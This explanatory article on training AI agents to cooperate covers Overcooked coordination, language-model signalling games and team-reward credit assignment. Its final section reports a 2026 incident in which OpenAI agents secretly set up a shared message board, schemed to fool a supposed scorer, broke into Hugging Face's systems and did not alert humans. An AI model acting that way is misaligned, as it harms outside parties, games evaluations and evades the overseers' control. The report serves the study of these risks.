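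A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob guesses the animal from the bulb that lights up. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob could identify the animal from any bulb. The agents don't need to agree on a convention, but self-play agents still fail with new partners because Bob has learned the meaning of only the few bulbs his training partner lights.

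To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play but started their games from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. The agents never trained with one another.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play score | Ordinary cross-play score | Cross-play score with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
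| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The varied starts closed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and much of it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, however, they also raised the self-play score to 269, which leaves a gap of 71 points. That is the kitchen where agents have to agree on a direction, so incompatible conventions may still be a problem there.

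These results suggest another reason FCP's beginners were so useful. A partner that moves at random leads the agent into situations that a skilled partner never would.

Agents that cooperate well with one another can still fail with people. In Cramped Room, where cross-play was nearly perfect, Gessler and colleagues found that the agents released by Carroll's group got stuck when a person left plates on several counters.

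Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers. In their harder version, a cook may see only part of the kitchen and may not know the recipe. In one layout, only one cook can see the recipe, and that cook can press a button to show it to the other for a penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a certain counter. They score 154 with their own partner and −55 in cross-play. Varied starts raise the cross-play score only to −17, and Other-Play raises it only to 4. FCP reaches 46 but scores only 64 with a copy of itself. Its population was fairly small, so it might do better with a larger one.

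Two other layouts have no such button. Agents have to work out a code during the game by seeing whether deliveries succeed, and no method averaged more than 23 in cross-play.

### New partners in new kitchens

Many recent methods are designed to produce more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, it was the only method to score above the average for playing with an expert human. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 self-play partners and an explicit objective that pushes their styles apart. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains with varied partners that play below their best, and reports fewer collisions with people per soup delivered.

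Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent in many kitchens so that it might learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined this idea with varied partners. They trained a population by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population, again in many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner's moves.

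In their simplest test, two agents share a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both stand on the same one. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions could handle the move, but when they also had a new partner, they scored only about half as much as the combined method because they had still developed their own conventions.

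In Overcooked, 73 people played with agents from six methods and scored highest with the combined method, which they also rated the most adaptable. They played in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens that the new agents had never seen but most of the others had trained in. Both kitchens belong to the benchmark that Gessler and colleagues criticise, so the goal-matching game is better evidence about conventions.

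### Language models and the light bulb

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people coordinate, so they might find common conventions without training together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with nine small games, including Cat & Dog. In that game, Alice sees which animal is present and Bob has to guess it. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a 5-point penalty, or signal without a penalty by leaving a light on or off. Each player can also end the game for a small reward.

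If Alice and Bob have agreed that "on" means cat, they earn 10 points. Without an agreement, the signal helps only if Bob happens to read it as Alice intended. If he does so with probability p and always guesses, the pair averages 10p − 10(1 − p) points, which is more than the safe 5 only when p is above 0.75.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed agents. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning of "on" was better, then chose "on" for cat because an action "usually" goes with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that it was natural for "on" to mean dog. On average, pairs of different models scored well below 5.

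Larger models were not reliably better. The small model Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Even a single model's choices changed with how the game was described. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent. Instead it always turned the light on. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" also changed what several models did, although the payoffs stayed the same. Other-Play removes the influence of such labels, but language models are influenced by what the labels mean.

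The paper's remedy is to give all the agents a short text of general principles for coordination. With this text, the models consistently chose the safe 5 points in Cat & Dog. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on Hanabi itself, including in cross-play.

### What a shared goal leaves undecided

A stronger team reward would not have helped in these games, because the players already shared a goal. The nine levers give the same reward, as do the two meanings of the light, so an agent can't use the reward to predict which one its partner will choose. Other-Play and the shared text both work by giving designers something else to agree on in advance, but a person who joins the game has made no such agreement.

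The reward also doesn't specify which agent does which job. *PopGen* (2026) tested Overcooked agents with partners that each did only part of the work. With a partner that served soup but never fetched onions, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot and did almost nothing else. The paper's own agent, trained with partners that played different roles, added about five onions per game. With a partner that filled the pot but never started it, the self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per game on average and served no soup, because it never started the pot either.

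People may also care about how the team reaches its goal. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person prefers to cook tomato soup. The FCP agent adds onions to the same pot anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing. Both players had the goal of delivering soup, but the agent had trained only with partners that made it from onions.

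## Language-model teams trained on a common reward

The language models that disagreed about the meaning of a light had never trained together. Developers can also train language models as a team and reward every member for the team's results. Several research groups have tried this since 2025, often with small models.

A language model acts by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text can be private reasoning, a message to a teammate or a command to a computer program. Each token is a choice, so episodes become very long. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) let each of four agents write up to 8,192 tokens, so a single team result could be the only feedback on more than 32,000 choices. Dota heroes also made thousands of decisions per game, but they received smaller rewards along the way. A team of language models often receives no reward until someone checks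 its final answer.

However, a language model has already learned from a great deal of text, so it doesn't start by acting at random. It may solve a problem in some of its attempts, and training can concentrate on making successful attempts more common.

### Comparing whole attempts

In StarCraft, PPO judged each action against the prediction of a value function. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, call a central value function expensive and unstable at the scale of language models. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without a value function. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average score of those attempts replaces the prediction. If attempt k scores Rₖ, its advantage is

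Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the other three less likely.

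If three of the four attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare result has more influence than a common one. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

To train a team, the designer has it attempt the same question four times. Everything any member writes during an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, called a *shared advantage*. The shared advantage compares one team attempt with another, whereas COMA estimates what would have happened if a single agent had acted differently.

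*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a shared advantage would penalize one agent for another's mistake. One agent searches a long conversation for evidence, and a second answers a question from what the first found. In three of four runs, the search misses the evidence, so the second agent reasonably but wrongly replies that the conversation does not mention the answer. With a shared advantage, these replies would get −0.58, the same as the bad searches. As in StarCraft, such errors in credit have to average out over many other runs.

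Ma and colleagues avoid this by having another language model read the four runs side by side and decide which agent caused the difference between them. Their method edits the written instructions, called skills, that each agent follows, and doesn't train any weights. When they planted harmful skills in the agents' libraries, the method judged every one correctly. An earlier method that judged each run by itself got two of them wrong, because a harmful skill looks helpful when the run succeeds.

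### Who learns and who gets the credit

MAPoRL (Park and colleagues, 2025) trains models that debate a question with each other. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rewarding both correct answers and discussion that corrects or persuades other agents. MAGRPO (2025) extends GRPO to models that write or program together. The models have separate weights and act simultaneously in each turn. They all receive the same advantage, based on a comparison of joint actions at that turn.

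The company Moonshot trained only one agent in its Kimi K2.5 system, the orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. The subagents' weights stay fixed, which gives the orchestrator a more stable environment to learn in but prevents the subagents from learning to work together better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

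An orchestrator could also learn to create subagents that add nothing. Moonshot's training signal includes a measure called "critical steps" that penalises work which only looks parallel. According to the survey, Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, rewards teamwork more directly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a reward that combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for taking a long time. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, a team's score rose from 13.6 per cent with a one-hour limit to 30.0 per cent with an eight-hour limit, while a single agent's score rose from 12.8 to 20.4 per cent. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, the team scored 32.9 per cent after 20 hours and the single agent 28.2 per cent.

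DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. A time limit doesn't cap total computation, so the team may have done better partly because more agents were working. The comparison also doesn't show whether the bonus helped, and in humanoid football, bonuses for teamwork had made the players worse.

Other methods keep a common result but adjust the credit for each agent. If a team calls a checking agent only when the problem looks hard, the runs that include the checker succeed less often than the rest. Comparing the checker's results with the average for all agents then gives most of its text a negative advantage, however well it checks. *Dr. MAS* (2026) instead normalizes each agent's results using that agent's own mean and standard deviation. Training was unstable and slow when all agents shared one mean and standard deviation, while separate values gave the steadiest training and the best final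 performance.

When all the agents shared one model, Dr. MAS scored higher than an earlier method, Stronger-MAS, on each of three sets of mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 54.8 against 50.0. When the agents had separate models, it scored higher than Stronger-MAS on two of the three sets.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies difference rewards to language models by comparing the team's result with the result when one agent is left out. In its experiments, one agent thinks about a mathematics problem and a second agent solves it. In the paper's other method, the agents rate themselves and each other, but the checked answer still determines most of the reward. These methods often improved results, especially on the MATH500 benchmark, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

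### Reward without cooperation

Mao and Perrault gave small language models a team reward in Cleanup, Harvest and Overcooked. Without help, the models couldn't play. In Cleanup, one untrained agent faced west, with the only visible dirt to its north, and fired its cleaning beam into empty sand. Agents using this model fired the beam in 95.8 per cent of 5,250 decisions and never turned. Training on single moves raised that share to 98.4 per cent. The team almost never earned a reward, so comparing its attempts gave almost no training signal.

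Mao and Perrault therefore replaced single moves with a menu of short tasks, such as cleaning the dirt at a particular spot, which a planning program then carried out. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, drafted the tasks from each game's source code. Rules derived from random play removed tasks that were impossible at that moment. The agents still had to learn which task to choose, but the designers had supplied much of the other knowledge they needed.

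All agents used the same base model. In the main version, each also had its own adapter, a small set of additional weights trained only on that agent's decisions. Every agent received the same advantage. The table shows average team results over 20 test games, with the menu in every row. Each trained version comes from a single training run.

| Training | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Harvest (apples) |
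|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| One adapter for all agents | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| One adapter per agent | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

In Cleanup, some agents have to clean while others eat. With a single adapter, an update that makes one agent clean more makes all of them clean more. The score sometimes jumped to about 55 apples during training but soon fell back. In Harvest, which doesn't require different jobs, the single adapter did nearly as well as separate ones.

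The result was the opposite in StarCraft, where separate networks sharply lowered the win rate on hard maps. This may be because StarCraft units mostly need the same skills, whereas Cleanup requires agents in similar situations to do different things.

Hughes and colleagues rejected the plain group total as a reward for Cleanup, partly because they expected it to produce lazy agents. In Mao and Perrault's experiment, seven agents with separate adapters learned to divide the work from the group total alone. Three ate apples, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. Mao and Perrault checked these roles in only one training run.

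Mao and Perrault compared two Overcooked kitchens. In one, Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can make soup alone, and the trained cooks never passed anything to each other. One cook put onions in pots in about 69 per cent of its choices, while the other waited in 72 per cent. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but the second cook was probably contributing something, even if the two weren't coordinating. The pair averaged more than 6 soups, while the busier cook delivered only 4 when playing alone and the other delivered 2.

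In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the cooks have to pass each other ingredients, trained agents delivered 7.57 soups per game as a pair and none alone. The training method was the same in both kitchens, so the agents learned to hand over ingredients only where the reward depended on it.

The score can also understate a change in behaviour, as it did in Harvest. Untrained agents destroyed all six patches of apples by about step 200 of 400. After training, about two and a half patches survived to the end on average, because roughly two agents picked apples while the others waited. In that test, the number of apples rose from 76.7 to 98.3, a 28 per cent increase that Mao and Perrault call nearly flat.

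### Learning to share information

Jha and colleagues trained teams in which all agents shared the same weights. The teams had no leader or assigned roles. Agents worked at the same time and could message one teammate or all of them at any time. Jha and colleagues changed the agents' names every episode so that they couldn't learn conventions tied to particular names, much as Other-Play prevents codes tied to a colour.

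Each problem had eight team attempts. If S is 1 when at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, the team reward was

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

A team that succeeds with half its token budget earns 0.875. Any success earns at least 0.75, so a team can't gain by giving up early to save tokens. Every token a team's members wrote received the same advantage.

In the first task, each of four agents received a number between 1 and 99, and at least one agent had to submit the full list in order. A model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded in 1.6 per cent of attempts before training and 93 per cent after 200 updates with the team reward. It reached 35 per cent when trained to imitate successful teams and 13 per cent when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list.

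The individual reward created a social dilemma. An agent that sends its number helps only its teammates, so each agent does better to wait for the others' numbers. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for agents that sent one, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. The silence did not look deliberate. Silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1 per cent of their turns and planned to send their number in 47 per cent, but many never sent it after a teammate's message interrupted them.

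During training with the team reward, the share of agents that read their messages before sending any fell from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent. By the end of training, in about 80 per cent of teams, every agent sent its number to everyone exactly once. The designers had suggested part of this behaviour, because the prompt told agents to share their numbers and included an example message with the number forty-two. Across all the training methods, when agents misstated their own number, they gave it as "forty-two" a quarter of the time.

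This cooperation carried over to somewhat larger teams. Training with the team reward beat the two alternatives by 80 to 85 percentage points with six agents, 53 to 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. All methods struggled with sixteen agents. Each new agent adds another number that can go missing. If each number reaches a given agent correctly with probability 0.95, that agent has the complete list 86 per cent of the time in a team of four (0.95³) but only 46 per cent of the time in a team of sixteen (0.95¹⁵).

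### Searching as a team

In the second task, agents looked for the exit from a branching set of 391 rooms. Any agent could find it alone, so Jha and colleagues compared the team with several agents that had trained and searched separately. This is a strong baseline because if one agent finds the exit a third of the time, at least one of four independent agents finds it 1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 80 per cent of the time.

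Before reinforcement learning, the teams with messages imitated scripted explorers that told each other which branch they were taking and which they had finished. The agents that trained alone imitated explorers that didn't communicate. The table shows how often, in per cent, at least one of four agents found the exit.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9 | 89.6 |
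| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Four agents trained alone | 81.8 | 80.2 |

Most of the teamwork came from the demonstrations. The agents kept using the two kinds of message from the scripts, and teams that trained without demonstrations reached only 13.5 per cent. The individual reward worked as well as the team reward, even though only the first agent to reach the exit could earn it. Jha and colleagues attribute this to teammates' reports, which help each agent find the exit. But sending reports also helps an agent's rivals, so the agents probably sent them partly out of habit learned from the demonstrations.

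Messages also helped agents with identical weights act differently. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, and agents without messages tended to choose the first, so they did much worse when the exit was behind the third. Agents with messages could claim different branches and succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was. Shared weights therefore don't have to cause the collapse that Mao and Perrault saw, as long as the agents' inputs differ.

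The gain from messages depends on the baseline. Teams with messages did 19 percentage points better than teams without them, but only 9 points better than four agents trained alone, because agents trained alone also spread out by chance. This 9-point lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7 points and significant, and with eight or more it disappeared because independent agents nearly always found the exit too. A single agent from the team did 8 points worse than an agent trained alone, so team training had made it more dependent on teammates.

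The agents' messages were unreliable even though they shared a goal. When an agent had seen at most half of a branch but reported it empty, the exit was in that branch 13 per cent of the time. In most of these false reports, the agent claimed to have checked every door. Teams succeeded 61 per cent of the time when an agent read a false report about the exit's branch, and 89 per cent of the time otherwise.

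Jha and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, on two tasks with small models, so their results may not hold for larger models or more open-ended work.

### Rewarding useful messages

A team reward depends only on whether the team succeeded, so a useful message in a failed attempt gets a negative advantage. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to reward the message itself. Their agents choose among four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The best option has the highest total, but each agent sees only some of the ratings.

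From the ratings an agent knows, a program can calculate the probability that each option is best. Chen and colleagues use this to define *team surprisal*:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

The sum of the agents' surprisals at the correct option falls as they become better informed, and a message earns a reward for lowering it. Suppose one agent reports a rating that raises the probability each of two teammates assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating the rating adds nothing, because the teammates already know it.

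Agents could exploit this by inventing ratings that favour the correct option. A statement therefore earns a positive reward only if it is true and the agent had evidence for it, and an invented statement earns a penalty. True information can also mislead at first, such as when the best option has one poor rating, so reporting it does not reduce an agent's information reward. A question earns a reward based on how much a truthful answer would help. Agents also earn a reward for making good choices and correct calculations from what they know, which encourages them to use their teammates' messages.

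Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way, and trained others in the same environment, rewarding only the team's final result. They tested the models on seven new tasks, such as combining facts from separate documents and solving mathematics problems through discussion. The table shows the average score across these tasks, calculated from the totals they report.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Information rewards |
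|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The new rewards added about 3 to 3.6 points over the outcome reward alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of rewarding messages, because part of the gain may come from the rewards for choices and calculations, which the outcome-only models also lacked.

The agents' discussions improved in some ways. On one task, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3 per cent of their private facts, up from 68.5 per cent. Across three tasks and all three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3 to 22.8 per cent. But the share in which an agent withheld information stayed at about 18.5 per cent, and agents still repeated steps in about 85 per cent of conversations.

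The method needs a training task in which a program has access to every fact and can calculate its value. When agents are fixing a large codebase or investigating an open scientific question, the value of a message may not become clear until much later, if at all.

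## OpenAI's cooperating agents and the Hugging Face incident

Most published experiments with teams of language models use a handful of small models. OpenAI trains far larger ones to work with other agents but has disclosed little about how. Most of what is public comes from interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier worked on programs for poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, and from reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways the company had not intended.

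### What OpenAI has said about the training

According to Understanding AI, Brown said in September 2026 that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other, and encourages them to reach objectives together. In *Noam Brown*, an interview by Patel (2026), he recalled that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, that messages from other agents distracted them, and that they seemed to prefer working solo.

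He has called cooperation "a very difficult thing to train", and he mainly attributes its eventual success to the models becoming more general and more capable. In 2025 he complained that other researchers' methods needed too much hand-holding. OpenAI's newer agents, by contrast, choose how to organise a task themselves.

OpenAI has not disclosed the reward. "Encourages" could mean that the agents share a team reward, that each agent is rewarded for its own task and messages help it earn that reward, or that the instructions simply ask the agents to collaborate. These arrangements can have very different effects, as Jha and colleagues found with their number-sharing agents. OpenAI also has not disclosed how it assigns credit within a team or how many agents train together.

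### What large teams add

OpenAI's largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours before OpenAI claimed a solution. 许 estimates in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* that they used about 130 billion tokens in total, or 13 million per agent.

Brown told Patel, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," and said that what mattered was a very powerful model. The figure is his judgment rather than a measurement. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are so expensive. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, mentions a separate debate about how much credit belongs to people, specifically how far Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to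 its starting point.

A single agent might eventually have achieved the same result. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses a measure from economics to estimate how much effort large teams waste. If N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, λ = 1 means that no effort is wasted, and lower values mean that more is. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which is similar to estimates for human teams.

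At those values, 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would need one to six years for the same work, and 1,000 agents would need 12 to 18 days. These figures are only a rough guide because the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim was different. They do suggest that Brown could be right about the credit even if OpenAI had a good reason to use a large team.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are consistent with this. According to Understanding AI, which cites the model's system card (the document that describes its tests), most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up given more time.

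By contrast, a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published on 17 September 2026, found that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. The paper tested so few tasks that it's hard to say how general these results are.

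None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training agents together. To measure that, a developer would have to compare a team that had trained together with an equally large team of equally capable models that had not.

### A message board that OpenAI did not plan

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

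OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to leave notes on a shared internal server, and over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on this message board at the height of the attack.

These 1,200 were a small and unusual group of OpenAI's agents. They would make up 6 per cent even if OpenAI launched only 20,000, and most came to the board after receiving a task that could not be solved as intended. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes agents that were already looking for help, and is weak evidence of what a typical OpenAI agent would do.

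The agent that started the main board first used it to ask for ideas about its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived. The first agent sent the new one its notes, and the new agent began handing out work to avoid duplicated effort. It sent hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that accepted them delegated parts to others.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) is partly right to describe the result as a "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss. The coordinator sent only about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Most messages weren't orders. By their count, about 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 made requests, and fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination.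 The attack itself had other coordinators, which assigned agents to separate "lanes".

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, using words such as HOLD, VETO and owner. In one case a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate with a copy looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, received no reply and went ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

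Much of this effort came from the agents' mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They had worked out within hours how to produce answers that would pass the test, and because OpenAI used no such scorer, they could have submitted those answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to trick the supposed scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

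### Helping at a cost

Sharing a discovery requires almost no sacrifice from an agent, but some agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One volunteered to try to force a restart of its own system and never reported back. The others then warned everyone not to repeat the test. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

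This looks like behaviour that a team reward would produce, but the agents often gave up little. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing its own task, and giving that up would raise the chances of 1,199 others by one percentage point each. The group would gain a net 11.5 passes or so, which is less than 0.01 per agent when averaged over all 1,200. An agent that weighed its own result and the group's average by the reward-mixing weight τ would therefore give up its chance only if τ were above about 0.98. An agent that expects to fail anyway has nothing to lose, so it would volunteer at any τ above 0.

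Many volunteers had seen an answer they were not supposed to have and believed the scorer would disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the agent that had first proposed leaving behind a script to report on the scoring removed its own script minutes before it submitted, because it had decided that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn.

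Wijk and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the hour when most joined. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Most of them therefore had their own reasons to join, though the investigators didn't check the sorting closely. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading throughout the investigation and was also one of the two models involved in the incident.

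The agents put the group's interests ahead of those of anyone outside it, much as the five heroes on a Dota team cooperated only with each other. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one.

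Some agents treated the board as the authority instead. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent complied. Objections from other agents could evidently stop an action, but agents seldom made them.

### Did training on shared objectives cause it?

Some direct evidence suggests a connection between the training Brown described and what happened in July. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took requests from other agents as instructions.

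Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding, in which agents profit from others' work without contributing, although any agent could use the knowledge posted on the board. This also suggests training on a team reward, since selfish learners in Cleanup leave the shared work to others. But agents can pick up the habit of contributing by imitation too, as they probably did in Jha and colleagues' search task, and language models have read a great deal about people helping colleagues.

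OpenAI's history of the incident suggests that training could also have taught the agents to cooperate without any shared objective. OpenAI traces the first message boards to ordinary training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether another agent had it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. The internal research model that drove most of the July incident trained during this period. If a note helped an agent finish its task, an individual reward would have strengthened the habit of leaving and reading notes. How much this explains depends on how often notes led to a reward and how many of the model's training runs had access to the board.

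OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, and agents were using the new one to communicate by 8 July, so they were not simply continuing an old conversation. The agent that started the main board also doesn't seem to have been acting on an existing habit. It first asked for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the server, and only after concluding that its task was impossible.

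Many other agents were in the same situation. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks were all looking for a general way to fool the scorer, and each could use whatever another discovered. The foraging robots cooperated over the heavy apple for a similar reason. The test also ran many agents at once, gave some of them enough computing budget to work for days, and failed to isolate them from each other. The pressure of being stuck and these flaws in the test could explain much of the cooperation, including why it grew so quickly, but they don't explain as well why some agents helped when they expected nothing in return.

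Similarity between the agents probably mattered too. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. A plan that convinces one copy is likely to convince another, which may partly explain why so many joined. Copies also tend to invent the same things. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first, and the practice spread. The agents could explain a new convention in plain words to readers much like themselves, whereas strangers playing Hanabi fail because they can't explain their private codes. However, similarity only helps agents coordinate on a goal and doesn't explain where the goal comes from.

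The agents also cooperated outside this test. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the sites to pool answers, apparently for a timed web-research task. A flaw in the cybersecurity test can't explain that case, but either a habit learned in training or pressure from a difficult task could.

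According to 许, Brown attributes the incident to misaligned goals, not to the multi-agent design. Cooperative agents can apply the same skill to the right task or the wrong one. Cooperative training may therefore have made the agents much better at cheating together even if it did not give them the goal of cheating.

An experiment could help show whether training in teams leads agents to give up real chances of success to help others. A developer could train two versions of the same model on the same tasks, one of them partly in teams, and test both with a message board. Some tasks would be solvable and others not, and some agents would meet copies of themselves while others met different models. If only the version trained in teams made these sacrifices, the training would be the likely cause.

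No such comparison is public, and the internal model may be hard to study now. Wijk and colleagues could not run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI also removed from their report some details of how it had trained and used the model, and their investigation did not cover the causes in training. On current evidence, training in cooperation probably made the agents more likely to work together, but it is unknown whether a team reward contributed.

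### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's report groups its planned changes under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company intends to monitor agents' written reasoning more widely and to work on alignment at every stage of training, including reinforcement learning. It does not plan to give up cooperation between agents. The report describes their communication as a possible source of risk but not as a problem in itself.

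A month later, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI presented teams of agents that divide up work as a product for its customers, according to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026). Such agents may meet agents that belong to other owners, and Understanding AI asks whether someone could trick a model trained to collaborate into working against its user.

The July message board gives some reason to worry. Anyone on it could post under any name. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 of the roughly 1,200 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent that received a signed instruction considered checking the signature, then carried out the instruction without doing so.
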